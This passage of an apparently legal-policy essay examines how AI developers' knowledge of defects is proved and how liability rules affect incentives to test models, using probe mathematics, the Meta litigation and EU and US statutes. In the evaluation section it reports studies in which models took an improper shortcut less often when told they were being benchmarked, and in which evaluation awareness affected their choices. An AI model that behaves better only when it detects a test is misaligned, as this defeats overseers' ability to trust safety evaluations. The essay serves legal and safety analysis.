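| Published system card | Staff who wrote and approved it, usually by release | Often overall rates, with few details of individual failures | Usually the released one |
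| Outside review | The reviewers, and the company once it receives a draft | Depends on the reviewers' access | Often an earlier one |
| Interpretability finding | Usually a few researchers | Can be very specific, but experts lack agreed standards | May not apply after retraining |

Unlike the red-team report, chat logs can prove exactly what version 5 told the patient. They are weaker evidence of what the developer knew, because normally nobody there has read the conversation. The Tumbler Ridge logs are unusual because employees reviewed some of them before the attack.

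A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what risks it found. A developer cannot easily deny knowing something it published there, but a sentence such as "the model sometimes gives unsafe medical advice" proves only that the developer knew of the risk in general.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviews can be more credible than a company's own account, but they are often less specific. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate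 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If a later Anthropic model caused a disaster, this review would help prove that the company knew experts doubted its methods. Anthropic commented on a draft, so somebody there had read it by 20 October 2026. The review would not prove that anyone knew of a particular defect or show what Anthropic knew before it received the draft. It would be almost useless in a case about medicine doses. It also concerned models that existed in July, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

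A second review shows how confidentiality can weaken published evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the missing material, but a claimant's lawyers could use the list to decide what to request, and a court could order disclosure on condition that the lawyers keep the material confidential.

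### What a probe measures

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to explain what it does. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to predict something about the text. To build one for planned violence, researchers collect conversations that people have labelled as violent plans or as harmless, record the activations for each, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. In its simplest form, a probe calculates:

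*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is a weight learned from the examples, and *b* is a constant. If there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and the constant is −1, the score is 1.5. A standard formula converts this to 0.82.

When the score is 0.82, the chance that the user is planning violence depends on how common such plans are. It could be 82% if half of all conversations involved them, as half of the training examples might. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations does, the chance is about 1 in 2,200.

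Researchers can also look for recurring patterns in the activations, called features, without labelled examples. They then name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most strongly. A feature named "deception" might respond to lies, but it might also respond to novels about liars.

Neither a probe's score nor an active feature is a human belief. A probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies violent plans, such as the names of weapons. The information it finds may also not affect the model's answer. Researchers can test whether it does by suppressing the relevant pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. A change shows that the pattern affected the answer, but it doesn't show what any employee knew.

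Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* describes lawyers who use brain scans to argue that a defendant could not have formed the intent that a crime requires. Courts have to decide whether that inference is scientifically sound, but the scan at least shows the brain of the person on trial. An interpretability probe examines the product, while the mental element belongs to people at the company that made it.

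Interpretability evidence could also be hard to admit under *Daubert*. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field lacks agreed standards, and that many studies use simplified tasks whose results may not transfer to realistic ones. Most methods also require direct access to a model's internals, so an outside expert could rarely repeat a developer's analysis without the developer's help. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) encourages judges to ask whether a model is being used for the purpose it was designed for. A probe built to compare models in a laboratory, for example, might be a poor guide to one user's intentions. The names given to features could also mislead jurors, who may hear that a "deception feature" was active and think the developer lied.

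As of early December 2026, no court was known to have relied on an interpretability finding to prove what a developer knew. Such a finding would most likely first be used as evidence of what a person had read and understood. For example, if a researcher sent the head of safety a message saying that a feature linked to confusing the two drugs was still active in version 5, and that suppressing it stopped the dangerous answers, the patient could use that message to prove what the head of safety had learned.

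### How much one alert proves

Suppose a developer turns its violence probe into a detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is a true case, 1 million conversations contain 100. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about 0.9%, are correct.

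Like the unread classifier flag discussed earlier, one of these alerts proves little by itself, even though it makes a true case about 90 times more likely.

The table shows how different changes would affect the chance that an alert is correct, taking each change separately.

| Change | Chance that an alert is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every true case | 1.0% |
| The false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% | 47% |
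| The developer monitors only a group in which 1 conversation in 100 is a true case | 48% |
| A second, independent detector of equal accuracy also gives an alert | 45% |

Catching more true cases hardly helps, because nearly all the errors are false alarms. A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes differ from the first's. If both react to the names of weapons, a crime novelist will set off both, and the second alert will add very little evidence. Repeated alerts about one user raise the same problem.

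Even 48% may fall short of the *Model Penal Code*'s "high probability". The best way to strengthen an alert is to have someone read the conversation, which might mention a real school and a date. The reviewer's understanding would then be much better evidence of knowledge than the detector's score. At three minutes each, reviewing all 10,089 alerts would take about 500 hours. Whether the developer should have spent that time is a question of negligence.

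### When a clean result helps the developer

Test records can also protect a developer. In *Walters*, the judge cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors when she found that it had used reasonable care. Suppose the medicines developer had put the same 200 questions to version 5 before its release and found no dangerous doses. The head of safety could say that she honestly believed the defect was gone. Her belief would be reasonable, although the test would not prove that version 5 was safe. With no failures in 200 attempts, the true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1.5%.

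A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model behaves better when its input looks like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the task included a line describing it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls these results tentative, and they come mainly from one artificial task.

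Rates like these would make a clean test record much weaker evidence of safety. A model that misbehaves 34% of the time has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row. If it detects the tests and its rate drops to 7%, that chance rises to about 23%.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses findings Anthropic published after examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

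Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This disclosure could help show that Anthropic interpreted its results carefully, but it would also make it harder for the company to claim later that it had completely trusted a test that found no problems.

The head of safety would be in a similar position if she had known that version 5 could recognise her team's 200 questions. She could strengthen her evidence by testing the chatbot on real users' questions, with their personal details removed, and by checking a sample of its answers after release. If those checks also found nothing, the patient would struggle to prove that the head of safety knew of the defect, even though the patient's chat log shows it.

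## Whether liability for knowledge discourages testing

A red-team report can prove what a developer knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to commission one. If many developers took that advice, laws against knowingly releasing dangerous products could put more dangerous products on the market. The argument has four steps:

1. Testing a model creates records of its defects.
2. Those records can prove that the developer knew of a defect.
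3. A developer that knew of a defect faces more liability than one that did not.
4. Developers therefore test less.

### How sound the premises are

Testing creates records, but so do customer complaints, worried messages between employees, and tests by outside researchers. A developer that stops testing will still have some of these other records, and it loses the chance to find defects before its customers do. It could instead keep testing and write less down, which reduces the legal risk but makes the results harder for colleagues to use.

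Not every record proves knowledge, and a clean test result can even protect the developer. The developer does not know the result before running a test, so it has to weigh the legal risk of a bad result against the protection a good one would give.

Knowledge increases liability only under some legal rules. It can determine whether a company has committed an offence, and it can expose the company to punitive damages, which American courts sometimes award on top of compensation. It makes no difference to strict liability. In negligence, a court may decide that a reasonable developer would have run the test, in which case not knowing about the defect is no defence. A developer that finds a defect and repairs it before release will usually have caused no harm to be sued for.

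Even where the first three steps hold, a developer may have stronger reasons to test. It may lose customers if its product hurts people, and defects are often cheaper to fix before release. A court may also treat the developer as wilfully blind if it strongly suspected a defect and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it. How much these reasons matter depends on the sums involved.

### A worked example

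Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new medicines chatbot has a defect that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would certainly find the defect, and repairing it would cost $40 million. If the developer does not know of the defect, it expects to pay for only 30% of the harm, because some victims will never learn what injured them and others won't be able to prove their claims. If it knows of the defect and releases the chatbot anyway, it expects to pay 150% of the harm, including punitive damages.

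Without the test, the developer's expected cost is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million. With the test, it pays $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding the defect. If it found the defect, it would repair the chatbot for $40 million rather than pay $150 million, so its expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × $40 million, or $9 million. Skipping the test therefore lowers the developer's expected cost by $3 million.

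The test is worth running for society as a whole. On average, testing and repairing cost $9 million and prevent $20 million of harm.

The table shows how the developer's choice would respond to different changes, taking each separately.

| Change | Expected cost of not testing ($ million) | Expected cost of testing ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | No test |
| The test is free | 6 | 8 | No test |
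| A knowing developer pays 300% of the harm | 6 | 9 | No test |
| A knowing developer pays only 30% | 6 | 7 | No test |
| An ignorant developer pays 45% | 9 | 9 | No preference |
| An ignorant developer pays 100% | 20 | 9 | Test and repair |

This developer avoids testing because a company that doesn't know about a defect can expect to pay for too little of the harm, not because of the extra penalty for knowledge. It would test only if that expected share rose above 45%. Doubling the penalty has no effect, because a developer that finds the defect will repair it and never pay the penalty. Abolishing the penalty would not lead the developer to test either, and if somebody told it about the defect, it would choose to pay $30 million for the harm instead of $40 million to prevent it.

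Damage to the developer's reputation could make up the difference. If a scandal would cost it a further $15 million in lost sales, whether or not it had known of the defect, testing and not testing would cost the same. A repair that made the chatbot worth an extra $15 million to customers would have the same effect. $15 million is small beside $100 million of harm, so many developers in this position would probably test without any change in the law. But reputation is a weaker incentive if the public is unlikely to trace the harm to the company, or if the victims are strangers and its customers do not much care.

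The threat of being found wilfully blind would have the same effect if the developer saw at least a 1 in 8 chance that a court would treat it as having known. In this example, though, the developer could cancel the test with little risk of that finding, because a 20% chance of a defect is far below the high probability that the American tests for wilful blindness require.

If the chance of a defect were 80%, staying ignorant would still cost less than testing, $24 million against $33 million, unless a court treated the developer as knowing about the defect. That would raise the cost of ignorance to $120 million. Treating wilful blindness as knowledge therefore gives developers a reason to test when they strongly suspect a defect, but it does little to encourage the routine testing meant to find less likely ones.

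### Liability and the value of information

The last row of the table illustrates a more general result in economics. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability gives people the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activities are. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes gains as much from preventing that harm as its victims do. It will therefore pay for a test when the information is worth more than the test costs.

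Negligence can produce the same result if courts treat the failure to test as negligent in itself. But if they ask only whether the company took proper precautions against dangers it already knew about, a company could lower the standard expected of it by learning less.

Requiring companies to publish test results can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can choose whether to investigate their products. In the model, mandatory disclosure benefits consumers once the information exists, but companies gather more information if they are allowed to withhold bad results.

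Suppose consumers would pay $110 for a product shown to be safe, $90 for one shown to be dangerous and $100 for an untested one. Half of all products are safe, and testing costs $4 per item sold. A company that must publish every result would average $96 per item after paying for testing, compared with $100 if it didn't test, so it does better by not testing.

If companies may stay silent, consumers cannot distinguish a company that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result. As long as silent companies can still charge $100, a company that tests could charge $110 half the time, when the result is good, and otherwise stay silent and charge $100. It would average $101 after paying for the test, so companies would start to test. Consumers would then grow more suspicious of silence, the price silent companies could charge would fall towards $90, and publishing a good result would bring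 a larger gain over staying silent.

This result depends on who pays for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion when companies are liable in negligence, but under strict liability the two disclosure rules are equivalent. Consumers who expect full compensation have no reason to pay more for a safer product, so publishing its test results does not affect a company's sales.

A right to stay silent about bad test results also protects AI developers less than it seems to, because a claimant's lawyers may obtain the results anyway. A company that expects this has some of the same reasons not to test as one that must publish. But the economic model concerns what consumers will pay, and a developer may have many other uses for a test result, such as deciding whether an AI model is ready to sell.

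### How Meta's research became evidence

The best-documented recent example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. More than a decade ago, it began hiring social scientists to study how its services affected users. In 2026, lawyers used some of that research against the company.

In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety and failing to protect minors from sexual predators, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. The state's law on deceptive statements covers only statements made knowingly. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

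Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, concludes that a company may be worse off legally for having employed researchers. Both juries heard evidence from Brian Boland, once an executive at Facebook, who said that Meta's internal documents and research seemed to be at odds with the image it presented to the public.

Neither case is over. In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to remedy a public nuisance (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

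Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by 52 attorneys general of American states and territories. MLex (2026) reported that the settlement interrupted a federal trial in which the states had shown the jury documents that they said proved Meta knew few teenagers used its safety tools. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for tighter regulation, says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages.

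These cases support the first three steps of the argument fairly well. Meta's research created records, lawyers used them as evidence of what Meta knew, and the company lost or paid to settle. But nobody can say how much less it would have paid without the research. Juries do not explain their verdicts, a settlement does not show which documents worried Meta most, and up to a third of the $17.1 billion depends on whether rival companies accept similar restrictions.

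The states also had some evidence that did not come from Meta, and Meta could not have prevented it by closing its research department. NYU's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026) describes an undercover operation in the New Mexico case in which investigators created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl. Child abusers soon flooded it with images and solicitations.

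### Whether Meta then did less research

Some evidence also supports the last step of the argument, but it is harder to interpret. In Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to court filings by American school districts, described by Carrier Management (2025), Meta then called off further work and did not publish the results.

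If Meta stopped the study because it feared lawsuits, this would be a clear example of a company choosing not to learn more. Meta denies that it buried the research. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, The National, 2025) reports that, according to a spokesman, the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That is at least possible, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But researchers usually respond to a flawed study by designing a better one. Meta also opposed unsealing the internal documents (Horwitz, 2025).

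Vanian writes that Meta began to restrict its research teams after Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, became a prominent whistleblower. Haugen gave internal research to journalists and regulators in 2021, almost five years before the verdicts, so the restrictions look at least partly like a response to bad publicity. This complicates the idea that concern for reputation makes companies test more, because a company may worry more about a leaked study than about the problem it describes.

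A company may also keep the research but control who sees it. During the federal trial, the states presented a 2023 chat among Instagram employees. According to MLex, the employees complained that company lawyers had redacted critical information about teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. If that is accurate, the company had paid for the research without letting its main decision-maker use it. This could be worse than skipping the test, because the records still exist and the redactions suggest somebody understood their importance.

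Some effects of the litigation suggest that liability can also encourage testing. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) expects companies to reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understand them. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the settlement will give an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal messages. Scientific American adds that a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online. The result may be more research into Meta's products than before, over which Meta has less control.

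Companies have sometimes avoided information for legal reasons. In 1984, the tobacco company Philip Morris closed a laboratory that studied nicotine. Victor DeNoble, who had worked there, later told Congress that the company feared his findings would hurt it in lawsuits. American courts can triple the damages for wilful patent infringement, which normally requires knowledge of the patent. The lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri wrote in 2003 that many companies responded by telling their engineers not to read patents.

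The patent example shows that strict liability may not remove the incentive to stay ignorant. A company that infringes a patent by accident is still liable for ordinary damages, yet many companies preferred not to know which patents they might be infringing. Software firms may face thousands of relevant patents, and designing around all of them could cost more than paying for the occasional infringement. Knowing about a patent then exposes a firm to a higher penalty without giving it an affordable way to avoid infringing. AI developers might face the same problem with defects that they can detect but do not know how to remove.

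### How little is known about AI laboratories

No published study appears to have measured whether fear of liability has led AI laboratories to test less. Vanian notes that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in research on how AI affects users and must now ask whether to keep funding it or suppress it. The question is reasonable, but it is not evidence that either company has cut back.

AI developers' behaviour after the computer intrusions of 2026 gives some reason to hope that liability for knowledge will not discourage testing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic responded by searching its own test runs for similar incidents. A company that wanted above all to avoid knowledge would not have searched. But both companies had other motives, including protecting the victims and avoiding the embarrassment of someone else revealing the intrusions first.

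In its subpoena, Alabama asks for the names of people at OpenAI who raised safety concerns. Employees who read about that request may hesitate to put a concern in writing, even if the company goes on testing exactly as before. The subpoena could also encourage managers to take written concerns more seriously, and it is too early to know which effect is larger.

Deliberate ignorance is also hard to study because a test that nobody ran leaves few traces. Researchers cannot rely on published system cards, because a laboratory chooses what to publish and may add tests for commercial reasons while dropping legally awkward ones. Better evidence would come from testing budgets before and after major lawsuits, or from messages explaining why managers cancelled particular tests. Litigation may eventually reveal some of those messages. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*,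 expects records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions to influence verdicts against AI companies too.

So far, one can say only that liability for knowledge gives companies an incentive to avoid testing, and that companies in other industries have sometimes acted on it. AI laboratories may be most likely to change how they record and share results, since lawyers already advise them to restrict access to legally sensitive tests.

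### Strict liability and objective standards

Legislatures could remove the advantage of ignorance by making liability independent of knowledge. The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a version of this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using AI systems for work that people used to do. In their view, courts should apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the systems, and replacing an employee with an AI agent should not reduce the care a company owes. Courts could treat a company as intending the foreseeable results of its system, or hold it to negligence or strict liability.

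In the worked example, a developer that did not test would pay $20 million on average under strict liability, so it would test. Negligence would have the same effect if the court concluded that a reasonable developer would have tested, which is correct on those figures. But a court can only reach that conclusion if it knows roughly how likely a defect was and how much finding it would have cost. For a new model, the only people who could estimate either may work for the defendant.

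Strict liability also makes developers pay for errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which was the judge's objection in *Walters*. A chatbot that helped a million patients and injured ten might be well worth having, but its developer would pay for the ten injuries and collect only a small part of what the help was worth. The developer might then withdraw the chatbot or make it refuse medical questions.

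Full liability also has no effect on a company that cannot pay. A developer with only $30 million of assets could lose no more than that, which brings its expected cost of not testing back to $6 million. Compulsory insurance could help, particularly if insurers required test results before setting a price.

A test record can increase liability even where the law does not require knowledge, because it may help victims prove that the chatbot injured them. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen has similarly pointed out that a company that polices itself well may uncover corporate crimes that the authorities would have missed. In work cited by Mukherjee and Chang, she argues that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself.

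Legislatures cannot remove the knowledge requirement from some claims. The constitutional rule on actual malice, for example, bars states from making OpenAI strictly liable in defamation to a public figure like Walters. Most countries would also want to keep a separate offence for people who knowingly endanger others, since paying compensation does not express the same condemnation as a conviction.

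### Narrower changes in California and the EU

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not change the mental elements of liability, and it leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

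AB 316 prevents a company from treating its model as an independent wrongdoer, but it does little for a claimant who has to prove knowledge. The company in the investor example could say that nobody there knew the statements were false, without blaming its AI system. AB 316 therefore changes the developer's calculation about testing only if courts would otherwise have accepted the autonomy defence.

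The EU has gone further for injuries and property damage. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury. Several presumptions make this easier to prove, though the company can try to rebut all of them.

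A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. This makes opacity less of an obstacle for the claimant.

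These presumptions reward testing in a way that knowledge rules do not. A developer facing a presumption of defect will want good test results to rebut it, and will have none if it never tested. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, so a developer that failed to look for a discoverable defect cannot rely on it.

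One objection is that a presumption may make a company pay for an injury its product did not cause, because the true cause is too complicated to establish. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination, damaged reputations or investors' losses. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in AI cases, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

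### Mandatory testing and reporting

If the law requires a test, a developer can no longer avoid liability by skipping it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document the results. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Like the equality duty in *Bridges*, these obligations apply whether or not the company already suspected a problem.

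California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summaries of their assessments. These developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. It does not prescribe particular tests, but it requires developers to follow the methods they publish.

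Catastrophic risk under SB 53 means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The defect in the worked example would probably not qualify. The maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation would also be too small to change the developer's decision, since the developer saves $3 million by not testing. Fines under the AI Act can be far larger.

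Requiring companies to publish results could discourage the voluntary tests that Polinsky and Shavell describe, but requiring the tests as well would largely prevent this. A developer may still choose easy questions or do only the minimum. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting outside evaluators choose some of the tests. Those evaluators will need close access to the model, and they will still miss defects that nobody has thought of.

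Companies may also report much less than they know. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from the American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok with the risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act required both companies to publish. It found a consistent gap between their public claims about safety and their internal data. Researchers could measure that gap only because courts had released the documents, which suggests that mandatory reporting works better alongside litigation than as a substitute for it.

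Confidentiality may limit the benefit too. Bansal and Hendrix report that states will apparently have to keep the audits under Meta's settlement confidential, so parents may never see them. Secrecy makes it easier for a company to be frank with its auditor, but the public then has to trust officials to act on what they read.

### Privileges for companies that test themselves

Another approach is to stop claimants from using some test results as evidence. Since 1996, American law has given lenders a privilege for certain tests they run to check whether they discriminate. For example, a bank might send Black and white testers with similar finances to apply for loans and compare how its staff treat them. Neither rejected applicants nor regulators can use the results to prove discrimination, as long as the bank takes appropriate corrective action if it finds a likely violation.

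The privilege covers only tests that create information the bank could not have found in its existing loan files. An audit of past loans, like the one in the earlier lender example, would not qualify. Sending invented applications through a credit model might qualify, because it would produce new data. The bank also loses the privilege if it relies on the results in its own defence.

A similar privilege for AI developers would make no difference in the worked example, because a developer that found the defect would repair it before release, leaving no victims to withhold the report from. A privilege matters more once a product is in use, because a test may then reveal harm to past customers that no repair can undo. Those customers also have the most to lose from the privilege, since they might have a good claim and never be able to prove it. The required corrective action should therefore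 include finding and compensating them where possible.

Texas's AI governance statute offers a defence instead of a privilege. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including red-teaming. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. These provisions give companies a reason to look for problems and fix them.

But the defence is rarely needed under the Texas statute, because the main prohibitions require intent, and a company usually knows what it intended without testing its model. The defence would be more valuable in a statute that imposed liability for unintended harm. It would also be better if it expressly required companies to fix the defects they find, since a company that leaves a known danger in place deserves no credit for testing.

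### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows specified steps. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, proposed one for developers whose models are used by professionals such as doctors. A developer would have to publish technical information about its model, including known failures, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, originally proposed a defence for developers if independent organisations had certified their models.

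The worked example shows when such protection could help. Suppose the repair prevents only 80% of the harm, and a developer unaware of the defect pays for 60% of the resulting harm. Not testing then costs $12 million on average. A developer that tests and repairs must pay for the remaining harm at the 150% rate, because its records show that it knew of the defect. Testing costs an average of $1 million + 0.2 × ($40 million + $30 million), or $15 million, so the developer does not test.

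A safe harbour could let a developer that tests and makes every reasonable repair pay only the 60% rate on the remaining harm. The cost of testing would fall to $11.4 million, so the developer would test. Victims of the remaining harm would receive less than if the developer paid the full penalty for knowledge, but without the safe harbour the developer would not test and there would be five times as much harm.

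The same safe harbour would fail to encourage testing if an ignorant developer paid for only 30% of the harm, because testing would cost $10.2 million and not testing would cost $6 million. Legislators would therefore do best to combine a limited safe harbour with a rule that makes ignorance more expensive, such as a duty to test. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a developer that pays nothing for the remaining harm has no reason to improve its repair.

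The main objection to safe harbours is that somebody has to decide which steps are enough. If the standard is too low, developers will meet it and stop. If competing private organisations certify models, developers may choose the least demanding one. Methods for testing AI also change so quickly that a list of approved steps could be out of date within a year.

Some proposals would protect outside testers instead. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues urged AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Such promises would weaken a developer's incentive to stay ignorant, because the developer cannot cancel an outsider's test, and the researcher's report can give the developer specific knowledge of a defect. Companies reply that attackers may pose as researchers. Outsiders also usually see a model only after its release, when the harm may already have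 begun.

### Florida's proposed criminal penalties

The Florida attorney general's 2026 proposal for new penalties against companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes would increase liability, whereas a safe harbour would reduce it. The proposal's effect on testing would depend mainly on the mental element legislators chose. If the offence required knowledge, it would increase liability only for developers who knew about a defect. In the worked example, this would not affect testing, because the developer can repair the defect. If nobody knew how to repair a defect, developers would have another reason not to test for it, unless they were willing to withhold the model.

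An offence with no mental element would avoid that problem, but it would make a company a criminal whenever its chatbot helped someone commit a crime, however carefully the company had tested it. Recklessness would be a better basis. A developer could then be guilty without knowing of the particular defect if it was aware of a serious risk, could have tested for it at reasonable cost, and released the model without doing so. A developer that tested for the risk and acted on the result would have good evidence that it was not reckless.
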